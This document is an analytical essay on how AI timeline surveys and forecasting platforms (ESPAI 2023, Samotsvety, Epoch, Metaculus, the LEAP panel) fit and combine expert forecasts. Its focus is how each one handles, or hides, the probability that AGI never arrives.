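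He blames the squared error, which counts a miss of five percentage points equally whether it occurs near 50% or near 99%. His remedy is the log loss. With q for the fitted probability at each point, it is

−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

When p is below 100%, the last term grows without limit as q approaches 100%, so fitting the other two answers at the expense of the 90% answer now adds a large loss. Adamczewski finds that log loss avoids the extreme errors, and estimates that squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

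Log loss is clearly better than squared error for people who give three dates, but it makes the fit very sensitive to the placeholder for "never". At the placeholder year of 100,000,000, Clara's earlier gamma curve gives a probability of non-arrival of roughly e^(−3,000,000), so with p = 0.9 the log loss there is about 300,000. A perfect match to all three answers would have a total loss of 1.3. The best gamma curve under log loss is nearly flat, with a total of about 1.5. It gives 29% at 20 years and 32% at 60, where Clara said 10% and 50%, and its median is tens of thousands of years away (own calculation). No gamma curve can match all three of her answers, so fitting by squared error effectively ignores her "never", while fitting by log loss takes it into account but distorts both of her dates.

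Adamczewski prefers to drop the two-parameter formula. His "flexible distributions" use interpolation to draw a smooth curve through every point a respondent gives. The method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. He argues that a particular curve should override an expert's answers only if there is a strong theoretical reason to use it, and he knows of none for AI timelines.

A curve of this kind would give Clara a 50% chance of arrival within 60 years and 90% within 100,000,000, so it would preserve much of her doubt over any period that matters. How much depends on the placeholder and on the rule for joining the points. If probability rises in a straight line against the logarithm of time, a simple stand-in for Adamczewski's method, Clara's chance of arrival within 600 years is 56%. With a placeholder of 10,000 years, it would be 68% (own calculation). In an exact fit,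 the date chosen to represent "never" therefore affects the forecast in ways that the gamma curve had hidden.

### Why the aggregate barely moves

The survey's headline curve hardly changes when Adamczewski replaces the individual fits, even though some of them are bad. Switching to log loss makes almost no visible difference to the aggregate, and the flexible curves make only slightly more. He also tried the Weibull and generalised gamma curves, each with both measures of fit, and again saw little effect. He finds this somewhat surprising and writes that he doesn't fully understand it, though he suggests that most of the fits were good enough for the bad ones not to matter.

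Another reason is that the misses least squares penalizes lightly also have little effect on the ESPAI team's average, since both the squared error and the average are calculated from probabilities. A fitted value that drifts from 90% towards 100% can be wrong by a factor of 777 in odds, but it can't be wrong by more than 10 percentage points. If 15% of respondents had a miss of that size, all in the same direction and at the same date, the average would move by 1.5 points. The HLMI curve gains 30 points between 2047 and 2110, or about half a point a year, so a shift of 1.5 points would move its median by roughly three years (own calculation).

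The same 1.5-point shift moves dates further where the curve is flatter. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. It gains about 0.04 points a year on average between those dates, so 1.5 points correspond to about 37 years (own calculation). His finding is therefore good evidence that the choice among these curves has little effect on the HLMI median, but weaker evidence about dates in the FAOL tail.

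The comparison provides no evidence about the probability that AGI never arrives, because every curve he compared reaches 100%. The formulas for the gamma, Weibull and generalised gamma curves guarantee this, and the flexible curves are also complete probability distributions over dates. Swapping one curve for another changes how quickly the last few per cent of probability accumulate. To test whether the assumption of eventual arrival matters, he would have had to include at least one curve that can level off below 100%, such as the mixture cure model.

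For the people who typed "never", even that test would probably change little. Only about four of the 774 FAOL respondents did so, so their curves can move the average by about half a percentage point at most (own calculation). The people who had no way to say "never" could matter more.

They include the respondents, at least 15% of the fixed-years FAOL group, who gave a 0% chance within 50 years, and so presumably 0% within 10 and 20 years. Three zeros don't determine a gamma curve, because a curve that stays near zero until year 50 and climbs around year 100 fits them almost perfectly, and so does one that climbs around year 10,000. The fitted curve can depend on the software's starting values and its rule for when to stop. Because respondents were split evenly between the two formats, these people account for at least 7.5% of all the FAOL curves. Whether their curves climb before or after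 2110 could change the average in that year by as much as 7.5 percentage points, which is about how much the average curve rises in 15 years at its pace between 2051 and 2110 (own calculation).

Adamczewski's histograms for 2080 and 2100 show FAOL respondents divided into two large groups, one with fitted probabilities near zero and the other near one. The gamma curve gives everyone in the lower group a date, including anyone who thinks full automation is impossible.

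## Combining forecasters when some curves stop short of 100%

The rule used to combine such divided forecasts into a single curve can preserve, eliminate or increase the probability that doubters assign to AGI never arriving. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) divides such rules into vertical and horizontal ones. A vertical rule fixes a date and combines the forecasters' probabilities for that date. A horizontal rule fixes a probability, say 25%, and combines the dates at which the forecasters reach it.

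Suppose Farid, Hana and Ivan agree about when AGI will arrive if it ever does, and use the earlier curve with a median of 20 years, G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). Farid and Hana are certain it will arrive eventually. Ivan gives it a 40% chance of ever arriving, so his curve is 0.4G(t).

After 20 years their probabilities are 50%, 50% and 20%. The mean of probabilities, which the ESPAI team uses, is 40%, and the median is 50%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability F into odds, F/(1 − F), which gives 1, 1 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.63, which converts back to a probability of 0.63/1.63, or 39%.

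The mean of years is a horizontal rule: it averages the times at which the forecasters reach the same probability. Farid and Hana each reach 25% after 8.3 years and Ivan after 28.3, so the combined curve reaches 25% after 15 years. The table shows the combined probability of arrival under each rule (own calculation).

| Rule | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
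| Mean of probabilities | 40% | 66% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Median | 50% | 82% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 39% | 69% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Mean of years | 30% | 39% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The mean of the probabilities is 0.8G(t), which leaves a 20% probability that AGI never arrives, the average of the three forecasters' 0%, 0% and 60%. The median is Farid's curve, and it would be the same if Ivan thought AGI impossible.

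Under the geometric mean of odds, Ivan's doubt slows the combined curve but doesn't stop it from approaching 100%. His odds never exceed 0.4/0.6, but Farid's and Hana's grow without limit, so the product does too. The combined curve reaches 50% after 28.9 years, compared with 28.3 years for the mean of probabilities, so readers can't tell from the 50% dates that only the first curve approaches 100%. In a large group, the rise can be extremely slow. With one forecaster like Farid and 99 like Ivan, the limit is still 100%, but the curve takes about 7,500 years to reach 90% (own calculation).

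The mean of years has the opposite problem. Ivan's curve never reaches 40%, so his date for that level is infinite, which makes the average infinite too. The combined curve levels off at 40% and has a never-mass of 60%, as if Farid and Hana had no opinion about whether AGI will arrive. *Angular Combining* assumes that every curve is strictly increasing, so that each probability has one date. Ivan's curve meets that assumption but still has no dates for probabilities of 40% or more.

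When every curve reaches 100%, averaging dates has some merit. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which this method beat averaging probabilities or log odds when the individual forecasts had large biases. It also changes the shape of the combined forecast. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities keeps both humps, whereas averaging their quantiles, the equivalent of averaging dates, gives a single hump in between. If one group expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2090, averaging dates puts it around 2060, when neither group expects it.

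### One firm sceptic or five mild ones

In another example, five forecasters again share G, but four are certain that AGI will arrive and the fifth is certain that it won't. Their mean curve is 0.8G(t). It would be the same if all five instead gave AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving.

For the five mild doubters, every rule gives 0.8G(t) because their curves are identical. For the group with one firm sceptic, the median is G(t), which drops the probability that AGI never arrives. The geometric mean of odds is zero at every date because the sceptic's odds are zero. Averaging the years in which the forecasters reach a given probability gives infinity at every level, because the sceptic never reaches it. The mean curve is 0.8G(t) for both groups, so readers who see only that curve can't tell which group produced it.

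The groups would also answer a later survey differently. After 20 years without AGI, the mild doubters should each have lowered their chance of eventual arrival from 80% to 67%, as calculated earlier. Everyone in the other group was certain, so none of them has changed their mind and their average is still 80%.

An analyst who trusted those five people equally at the start should now give the sceptic twice the weight of each of the others, because the sceptic was certain that 20 years would pass without AGI and the others gave that a 50% chance. The weighted average is then (4 × 0.5)/(4 × 0.5 + 1), or 67% (own calculation). The mean curve is therefore still a sensible guide for someone who doesn't know which forecaster is right, even though it no longer describes what the group believes.

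### Mean and median in ESPAI 2023

Both kinds of doubt may be present among the ESPAI respondents, and Adamczewski shows how much the combining rule matters there. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, most of the fitted curves give very low probabilities, and a minority of high ones lifts the mean well above the median. The two camps appear in 2080 and 2100. By 2200 the median has overtaken the mean. By 2500 most respondents' curves treat full automation as nearly certain, but the rest are low enough to leave the mean far behind. (It doesn't reach 80% until 2843.)

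The HLMI forecasts show the same pattern, but less strongly. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it always suggests more confidence than the mean.

Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience, though he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". Taking the median of the probabilities (vertically) or of the years (horizontally) gives the same curve, so he doesn't have to choose between them. This still works when some people answer "never", provided "never" counts as later than any date and the group has an odd number of members.

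A drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how doubtful the most skeptical respondents are. If the respondents with the lowest probabilities for 2500 all moved to 0%, the median wouldn't change. Adamczewski partly makes up for this by shading the range of the middle half of respondents around his curve. For 2103 that range runs from 25% to 100%, which shows that a quarter of respondents were at 25% or below, although the median is 80%.

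He couldn't use the other two rules. The mean of years is useless on these data because a few enormous answers dominate it. For a 10% chance of FAOL, the median answer is 40 years and the mean is about 508,000 years.

The geometric mean of odds fails because, in nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and having both makes it undefined. Computer arithmetic also adds a bias, since standard software can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Better software would fix the rounding, but it wouldn't remove the 0% and 100% answers that many respondents typed themselves.

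One remedy is to cap extreme probabilities before combining them. Adamczewski tried several caps. He found that the mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when he raises probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowers those above 90% to 90%. He considers that cap far too severe for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates, and he rejects capping for headline results because the choice of cap affects them so much.

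The combined never-mass for Farid, Hana and Ivan depends on the cap, which none of them supplied. With caps at 10% and 90%, their combined curve levels off at 79%, close to the simple mean of 80%, leaving a never-mass of 21%. With caps at 1% and 99%, it levels off at 95%, leaving 5%, and with caps at 0.1% and 99.9%, it levels off at 99%, leaving 1% (own calculation).

### Pooling two questions at once

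Adamczewski's recommended curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. It differs from the published curves partly because he uses the median and partly because he pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that each question has equal weight. (His flexible curves make little difference.)

Pooling the questions while keeping the mean separates the two effects. The table shows the result, calculated for this report by drawing straight lines between the known points of the two mean curves, including the 10% date of 2037 that Grace and colleagues give for FAOL.

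| Year | HLMI, mean | FAOL, mean | Equal mix of the two | Adamczewski's median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 50% | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| 2073 | 62% | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| 2103 | 77% | 46% | 62% | 80% |

Pooling the questions accounts for nearly all of the shift in the 50% date. The mean of the pooled answers would be about 47% in 2073, so switching to the median hardly changes that figure. At the two ends, the median lowers the 2048 figure by 14 points and raises the 2103 figure by 18. The probability left after 2103 therefore falls from about 38% to 20%, even though no respondent changed an answer.

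Adamczewski pools the questions because readers tend to remember only one number, usually the earlier one. Of seven articles he found that cited either result, six gave only HLMI. His concern is fair, but pooling makes any remaining doubt harder to interpret. Only the HLMI question rules out major disruption to science, so a catastrophe that ends AI research should count toward "never" in the FAOL half of the pooled sample but not in the HLMI half.

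### Averaging probabilities or odds

The main argument for using the geometric mean of odds is that it is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the mean of probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and the other says either 1% or 0.1%. Changing the second forecast from 1% to 0.1% lowers the mean of probabilities only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the second forecaster has good reasons for such a low number, the mean of probabilities largely fails to reflect them.

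The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that an extreme probability doesn't necessarily rest on stronger evidence, and that a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds without limit. In an average of probabilities, one person in a hundred can move the result by at most one percentage point. The post also points out that averaging odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, if we average Farid, Hana and Ivan's odds separately for AGI arriving within 50 years, arriving later and never arriving, we get 69%, 13% and 0%, which add up to 82% (own calculation). An analyst who averages only the cumulative curve won't notice the missing 18 points, because the curve assigns them to arrival after year 50.

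A commenter on the post replied with a simulation in which every expert watches the same stream of evidence but stops at a different, unknown time. Averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, did better in that simulation. The commenter also says that on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the mean of probabilities. That record is relevant to a question such as "AGI by 2030?", but it can't settle how to combine beliefs about "never", because no platform can ever score that answer.

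The research organisation Epoch AI used both rules in its literature review of timeline forecasts for transformative or general AI. It averaged the probabilities from five quantitative models because each starts from different assumptions. If exactly one model's assumptions are true, the overall probability of AGI is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the probability that each model's assumptions hold. Epoch used the geometric mean of odds for five forecasts based on people's judgement, which already take many considerations into account. Its staff supplied the weights in both cases.

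| Forecasts combined by Epoch | By 2100 | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, mean of probabilities | 54% | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds | 88% | 2045 | 2107 |

The choice of rule explains little of the gap between the models and the judgements at 2100. Applied to the figures Epoch prints for that year, both rules give 51% for the models (the published 54% comes from fitted gamma curves). For the judgements, the mean of probabilities gives 85% and the geometric mean of odds gives 88% (own calculation). The rule should matter more for the 90% dates. The faster models' odds grow without limit, as Farid's and Hana's do, and this raises the geometric mean of odds, while the mean of probabilities can't reach 90% until the slower models' probabilities rise enough.

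Epoch's reason for averaging the models' probabilities applies equally well to the probability that AGI never arrives. If a model's assumptions imply that AGI is impossible, the model's weight should count toward that probability. But Epoch first fitted a gamma curve to every forecast, and gamma curves always approach 100% eventually, so the average could not include any probability that AGI never arrives.

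### Atkinson's notebook and the missing 11%

Among the judgements, Epoch gave the most weight, 40%, to forecasts from Samotsvety, a team whose members have strong records in forecasting contests. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) lists eight members' answers. The milestone they forecast was a system that can pass for a human under hostile questioning, even when the judges compare it with a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts.

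Two of the eight forecasters left blank the date by which AGI would be 90% likely to have arrived. Both explained that they put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%, because a catastrophe might come first. The team's published mean for the 90% date, 2164, averages only the six dates the others gave (own calculation). Counting the two blanks as "never" would have made the mean infinite.

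David Atkinson combined the same eight forecasts in a notebook he wrote while updating Epoch's review. He fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and took the geometric mean of the odds. His combined curve gives a 28% chance by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, and reaches 90% in 2104.

The members' raw answers for 2100 average 81%, or 82% using the geometric mean of their odds, so most of the rise to 89% comes from the gamma curves. One of the two members with a blank gave a 50% chance by 2034, 75% by 2050 and only 78% by 2100. A gamma curve through the 2034 and 2050 answers reaches about 96% by 2100 (own calculation). Atkinson's fit may weigh the answers differently, but no gamma curve can rise as quickly as this member's answers do up to 2050 and then almost stop.

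All of the remaining 11% on Atkinson's curve is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100, because each of the eight fitted curves eventually reaches 100%. The 11% therefore doesn't give the team's probability that AGI never arrives, or even an upper limit on it.

The original answers leave more room for doubt. Their average residual mass after 2100 is 19%, and part of it must be never-mass. The two members with blanks each have between 10% and 20%. The other six could have none, or as much as their answers allow, which is 7% and 9% for the two who were above 90% by 2100 and 10% for each of the other four. The average never-mass of the eight is then at least

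(2 × 10%) / 8 = 2.5%

and at most

(2 × 20% + 7% + 9% + 4 × 10%) / 8 = 12% (own calculation).

Atkinson's 11% falls inside this range only by coincidence.

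## Community forecasts and the probability beyond the last date

Metaculus forecasters have to submit a complete probability curve, whereas the two Samotsvety members who doubted that AGI would ever be 90% likely could leave the date blank. For a question about when something will happen, Metaculus shows a range of dates, and the forecaster drags sliders to place a bell curve over it. Forecasters can add up to four independent curves and weight them, so someone who expects AGI either soon or much later can draw two peaks.

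On Metaculus, each end of a question's range is either open or closed, and forecasters can place probability beyond an end only if it is open. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to leave an end open if there is even a small chance that the answer lies beyond it, and to avoid excessively wide ranges.

The forecast curve stops at an open upper bound. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform collects only the total probability beyond that bound and scores it like the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, the range for a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended on 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "> March 29, 2022". A forecaster would have received the same score whether the booster flew in April or never flew at all.

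### The two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) covers dates from March 2020 to the start of 2200. In early 2025, the latest date covered by *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 25 December 2199.

The weaker question began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It required one system that could pass a Turing test, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The other question has stricter criteria, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and the assembly of a model Ferrari, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which keeps a copy of the question's page. Neither question requires a machine that can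 do every human task, so their dates should be earlier than ESPAI's for HLMI.

The original wording of the weaker question specifies how a qualifying system would resolve it, but not what happens if none appears. Under the general rule for open bounds, the question resolves as later than 2200 if nobody has built such a system by 1 January 2200. There is no "never" outcome, and no later check would distinguish a system that never arrives from one that arrives in 2201.

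The table shows what dated copies of the two questions reported.

| Question | Copy | Median | Above the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 2.0% |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.5% |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 2.3% |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | not shown |
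| First general AI | Metaculus, December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 2.7% |
| First general AI | Metaculus, February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 1.7% |
| First general AI | Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | September 2032 | not shown |
| First general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | not shown |

The chart in the March 2026 copy runs only from 2020 to 2079. If that is the new range and not a cropped display, the probability above the bound now also includes arrivals between 2080 and 2199, so it isn't comparable with the older figures.

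In October 2026 the middle half of the curve for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The lower end had already passed, so the community put about a quarter of its probability on past dates, although the question was still open. This can be reasonable, because the question resolves to the date when the developers first described the system publicly, and the judges may recognise only later that it qualifies. But some of these forecasts may be out of date. If no existing system qualifies, that quarter must be removed and the rest rescaled. The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the published points puts this at about October 2028, 13 months later than the stated median (own calculation).

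### What the 2% contains

Anywhere from none to all of the 2.3% that the August 2025 forecast placed beyond 2200 could be the probability that AGI never arrives, with the rest belonging to arrivals after 2200. The median is 19 April 2027 however the 2.3% is divided, because the division doesn't change any probability before 2200.

The median does move later if the extra probability that AGI never arrives is taken from dates inside the range. Suppose the October 2026 curves are conditional on AGI arriving, and there is a one in three chance that it never does. The total probability of arrival then reaches 50% at the published curve's upper quartile, because 0.5/(2/3) = 75%. The median for the first general AI would move from November 2030 to October 2036, and the median for weakly general AI from September 2027 to November 2029 (own calculation). If more than half of the probability lay above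 the upper bound, the median would be beyond 2200 or would not exist, and readers couldn't tell which from the platform's data.

If 2.3% of the probability lies beyond the bound, the median conditional on AGI arriving before the bound is the date at which cumulative probability reaches 48.85%. For the August 2025 forecast of weakly general AI, this is about three weeks before the published median. For the February 2025 forecast of the first general AI, the difference is about six weeks (own calculation, using linear interpolation between the quartiles). Which median is used therefore hardly matters for these two forecasts, provided one accepts the 2% estimate.

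Metaculus also has a format for conditional forecasts, but both the condition and the outcome must be yes-or-no questions. Forecasters could give the chance of AGI by 2040 given AGI by 2100, but not a whole curve of dates. If the condition fails, Metaculus annuls the forecast and doesn't score it. Other questions include the condition in their wording. For example, in October 2026 the community expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after the first weakly general AI, but that figure doesn't show how likely weakly general AI is to arrive at all.

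The 2% may not measure what forecasters believe about "never". Anyone who draws a wide bell curve puts some probability above the upper bound, perhaps without thinking about it. The other end of the range gives an idea of how much of this probability is noise. In the 2025 copies, the community put 0.1% or 0.2% on weakly general AI having arrived before March 2020. The probability above the upper bound is around ten times larger, so most of it is probably deliberate.

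The method of combining forecasts may also hide doubt that AGI will ever arrive. Metaculus describes its Community Prediction as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, but a median of whole curves could be calculated in two ways. If the platform takes the median probability at each date, a minority's doubt disappears, as Ivan's did. If it averages the curves and then finds the median date, that doubt still counts toward the probability above the upper bound. Under either method, the extra weight on recent forecasts probably reduces the influence of people who expect AGI never to arrive. Someone who reached that view in 2021 has little reason to update their forecast, so it loses weight whenever someone else updates theirs.

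Scores give forecasters little reason to think hard about the tail. The weaker question is due to stay open for 180 years, and Metaculus averages scores over the whole scheduled period, counting the time after an early resolution as zero. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, only the first ten years would add to the score. The best possible score on a question of this type is 183, so a perfect forecaster would receive about 10 (own calculation). Forecasters still cannot expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. But those who put a large probability above the bound would have to wait until 2200 to be proved right, and a global catastrophe that prevented AGI might also leave nobody to calculate their scores.

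### Forecasters who explained their tails

The probability a forecaster places after the last date can include the belief that AGI will never arrive. In a 2020 online thread, people drew their own curves for human-level AI and explained them. One participant, who worked on computer hardware for large language models, thought AGI was physically impossible with classical computers. He saw quantum computing as the only hope, so he drew a peak between 2035 and 2037 and nothing afterwards. He then moved the remaining probability to after 2100 at a friend's suggestion. On the chart, his belief that AGI would otherwise never arrive now looks the same as a forecast that it will arrive after 2100.

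Another participant put 15% beyond 2100 to cover two possibilities. Either humanity reaches a stable state in which nobody can build AGI alone, or a catastrophe ends AI research. In an earlier version of the forecast, the stable state lasted only as long as it took to make AGI safe, after which people would build it. The 15% therefore combines a delay with a permanent end to AI research.

A third forecaster gave a combined 15% to a disaster and to a world that never builds AGI because narrower AI services do most of the useful work. He counted such a world as "never", but ESPAI's definition of HLMI doesn't require a single system, so a wide enough set of services would count as arrival under that definition.

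The most doubtful forecast in the thread did separate the two outcomes, giving 52% to AGI never arriving and 26% to its arriving after 2100. It gave another 1% to AGI having already arrived, which leaves 21% for the rest of the century. The total probability of arrival is therefore 48%, so the forecast has no unconditional median arrival date. If the chart had shown only the combined 78% beyond 2100, readers could not have known that two thirds of it was the probability that AGI never arrives (own calculation).

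A large tail doesn't require any never-mass at all. One participant started from a rule of thumb that gives even odds that something will last at least as long again as it already has. AI research was then 64 years old, counting from the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and the rule gives

probability of no AGI within t years = 64 / (64 + t).

The curve's probability that AGI has not yet arrived falls to 50% after 64 years, 25% after 192, and eventually zero, so the curve is a proper distribution that leaves no probability for AGI never arriving. The participant also believed there was about a 10% chance of no AGI for 500 years or more, and remarked that the curve, which gives 11% (64/564), already matched this well. On a Metaculus question ending in 2200, the same curve would put 26% above the upper bound, all of it for AGI arriving later rather than never (own calculation). Some expert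 panels avoid the ambiguity between "later" and "never" by first asking whether AGI will arrive at all.

### Refitting the Samotsvety forecast

When a published forecast gives only probabilities by date, an analyst can try to infer the probability that AGI never arrives from the shape of the curve. Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast is a good test because the inference can be checked against the members' comments. Yagudin and colleagues report average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, for a milestone adapted from a Metaculus question.

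A lognormal curve has two adjustable numbers, so the first two points determine it and the third tests it. The curve becomes a straight line if one plots the bell-curve value of each probability, Φ⁻¹(F), against the logarithm of the waiting time. Suppose "by 2030" means by the start of that year, and likewise for the other dates. From 21 January 2023 the waits are 6.94, 26.94 and 76.94 years. The bell-curve values for 31% and 63% are −0.496 and 0.332, so the slope is

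(0.332 + 0.496) / (ln 26.94 − ln 6.94) = 0.610.

Continuing the line to 2100 gives

0.332 + 0.610 × (ln 76.94 − ln 26.94) = 0.972,

which corresponds to a probability of 83.5%. If "by 2030" means by the end of the year, each wait is a year longer and the prediction is 84.3%. The forecasters said 81%, so the curve is too high by roughly three percentage points (own calculation).

The mixture cure model, F(t) = πG(t), can account for the gap by levelling off at π, below 100%. If G is lognormal, π must be chosen so that 0.31/π, 0.63/π and 0.81/π, converted to standard normal quantiles, fall on a straight line against log time. If the forecast dates refer to the start of each year, π = 0.919 fits. The quantiles are then −0.420, 0.483 and 1.182, and the slope is 0.666 between both pairs of neighbouring points. The probability that AGI never arrives is therefore 1 − 0.919, or 8.1%. If the dates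 refer to the end of each year, it is 9.9% (own calculation).

The estimate of 8% to 10% looks reasonable because the members' individual answers implied an average between 2.5% and 12%, though it depends entirely on a gap of about three points at one date. The next table shows how small changes in that gap affect the estimate (own calculation; each range covers the two readings of "by").

| Change to the calculation | Never-mass |
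|---|---|
| None | 8% to 10% |
| 80% by 2100 instead of 81% | 11% to 12% |
| 82% by 2100 instead of 81% | 5% to 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds (30%, 63%, 82%) instead of the mean | 6% to 8% |
| One forecaster left out | 2% to 5% |
| Log-logistic curve instead of lognormal | 5% to 7% |
| Gamma curve instead of lognormal | 16% to 17% |

Each one-point change in the 2100 figure changes the estimated probability that AGI never arrives by two or three points. The eight answers for 2100 have a standard deviation of 9 points, so the standard error of their mean is 9/√8, or about 3 points, which is as large as the gap. The group's probability of AGI by 2100 also changed by more than 3 points in a short time, from 73% in its previous forecast in late 2022.

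The fifth row leaves out one of the two members who gave no 90% date, the one whose answers barely rise after 2050. Removing this forecaster cuts the estimate by at least half, so in that respect the estimate does reflect real doubt. But the other member who left the 90% date blank gave 65% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and a colleague who gave the same two figures named 2250 as the 90% date. Their probabilities for 2050 and 2100 can't show which of them expects a permanent obstacle.

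The last two rows change only the formula. A log-logistic curve resembles the lognormal but has a heavier tail, so it puts more probability on late arrivals and less on AGI never arriving. A gamma curve through the first two averages reaches about 90% by 2100, nine points above the third. Closing that gap requires a 16% to 17% probability that AGI never arrives, which is more than the members' own statements allow. The three averages alone could not have ruled out this estimate, because each of these cure models fits all three exactly.

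The choice also greatly affects the 90% date. The plain lognormal curve reaches 90% between 2141 and 2151, close to the published mean of 2164. If the two blanks count as later than any date, the median of the eight answers lies between 2200 and 2250. The lognormal cure model reaches 90% only around 2300 under the start-of-year reading, and several centuries later under the other reading (own calculation).

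## Asking whether AGI will arrive separately from when

If forecasters state how likely AGI is to arrive, readers don't have to infer it from the shape of a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to asking for this probability in spring 2026, in a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. They answer the same questions as about 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

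In the survey's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expect this to happen, if it does. These answers match the two parts of a mixture cure model with a deadline added. The probability takes the place of π, and the year describes G.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against 2025 performance, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote mentions "top human performance" instead, which would be a higher bar.)

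LEAP's definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. But it requires a product on the market. If a government banned companies from selling AGI but let them build it, the ban would prevent LEAP's milestone but not ESPAI's.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, based on the number who completed both this wave and the first. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public. On a related question, the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

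### From conditional to total probability

Multiplying each conditional probability by the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 gives the total probability (own calculation):

by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

By the quantile rule, the unconditional median is the date at which the conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, linear interpolation puts the median halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. A lognormal curve through the same two points gives 2056, so the choice of interpolation matters little here.

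The superforecasters' conditional median of 2047 likewise corresponds to a 40% total probability of AGI by that year. If their 75% date is also 15 years after their median, their unconditional median is 2054 or 2055 (own calculation).

The institute states the condition in its text, but its section heading reads "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Retellings then omit the condition. In the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) criticises an industry report for predicting AGI in 2027 without defining it. Lee carefully reproduces LEAP's definition, but then gives the panel's median as 2050 without mentioning the 80%.

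A reader who takes 2050 as the unconditional median puts the chance of AGI by that year ten percentage points too high. The error in dates is larger at higher probabilities, as the next table shows (own calculation; the 75% date assumes the probability rises in a straight line from 2065 to 2100).

| Probability | Date given arrival before 2100 | Date without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
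| 50% | 2050 | 2057 or 2058 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |

Some panelists may also have overlooked the condition. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about an earlier LEAP question, says respondents probably misread that question because it was long and complicated. If everyone had ignored the condition on AGI, their dates would already be unconditional, and multiplying by 0.8 would discount them twice.

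Judging by the figures, most panelists understood the question. With the condition, their total probability rises by 20 points between 2050 and 2065 and by another 20 over the following 35 years. That is a more natural slowdown than the rises of 25 and then only 5 points that would result without it.

The dates may already be too late. During the survey, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, reported a length of 3.1 hours at 80% success, close to the 3.4 hours experts had expected by the end of the year. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, and experts somewhat less. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many forecasters were reconsidering their timelines by November. A new wave of LEAP could therefore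 give quite different dates, but readers would still have to convert them in the same way.

### What the other 20% contains

The experts' remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and AGI arriving without most panelists agreeing that it has.

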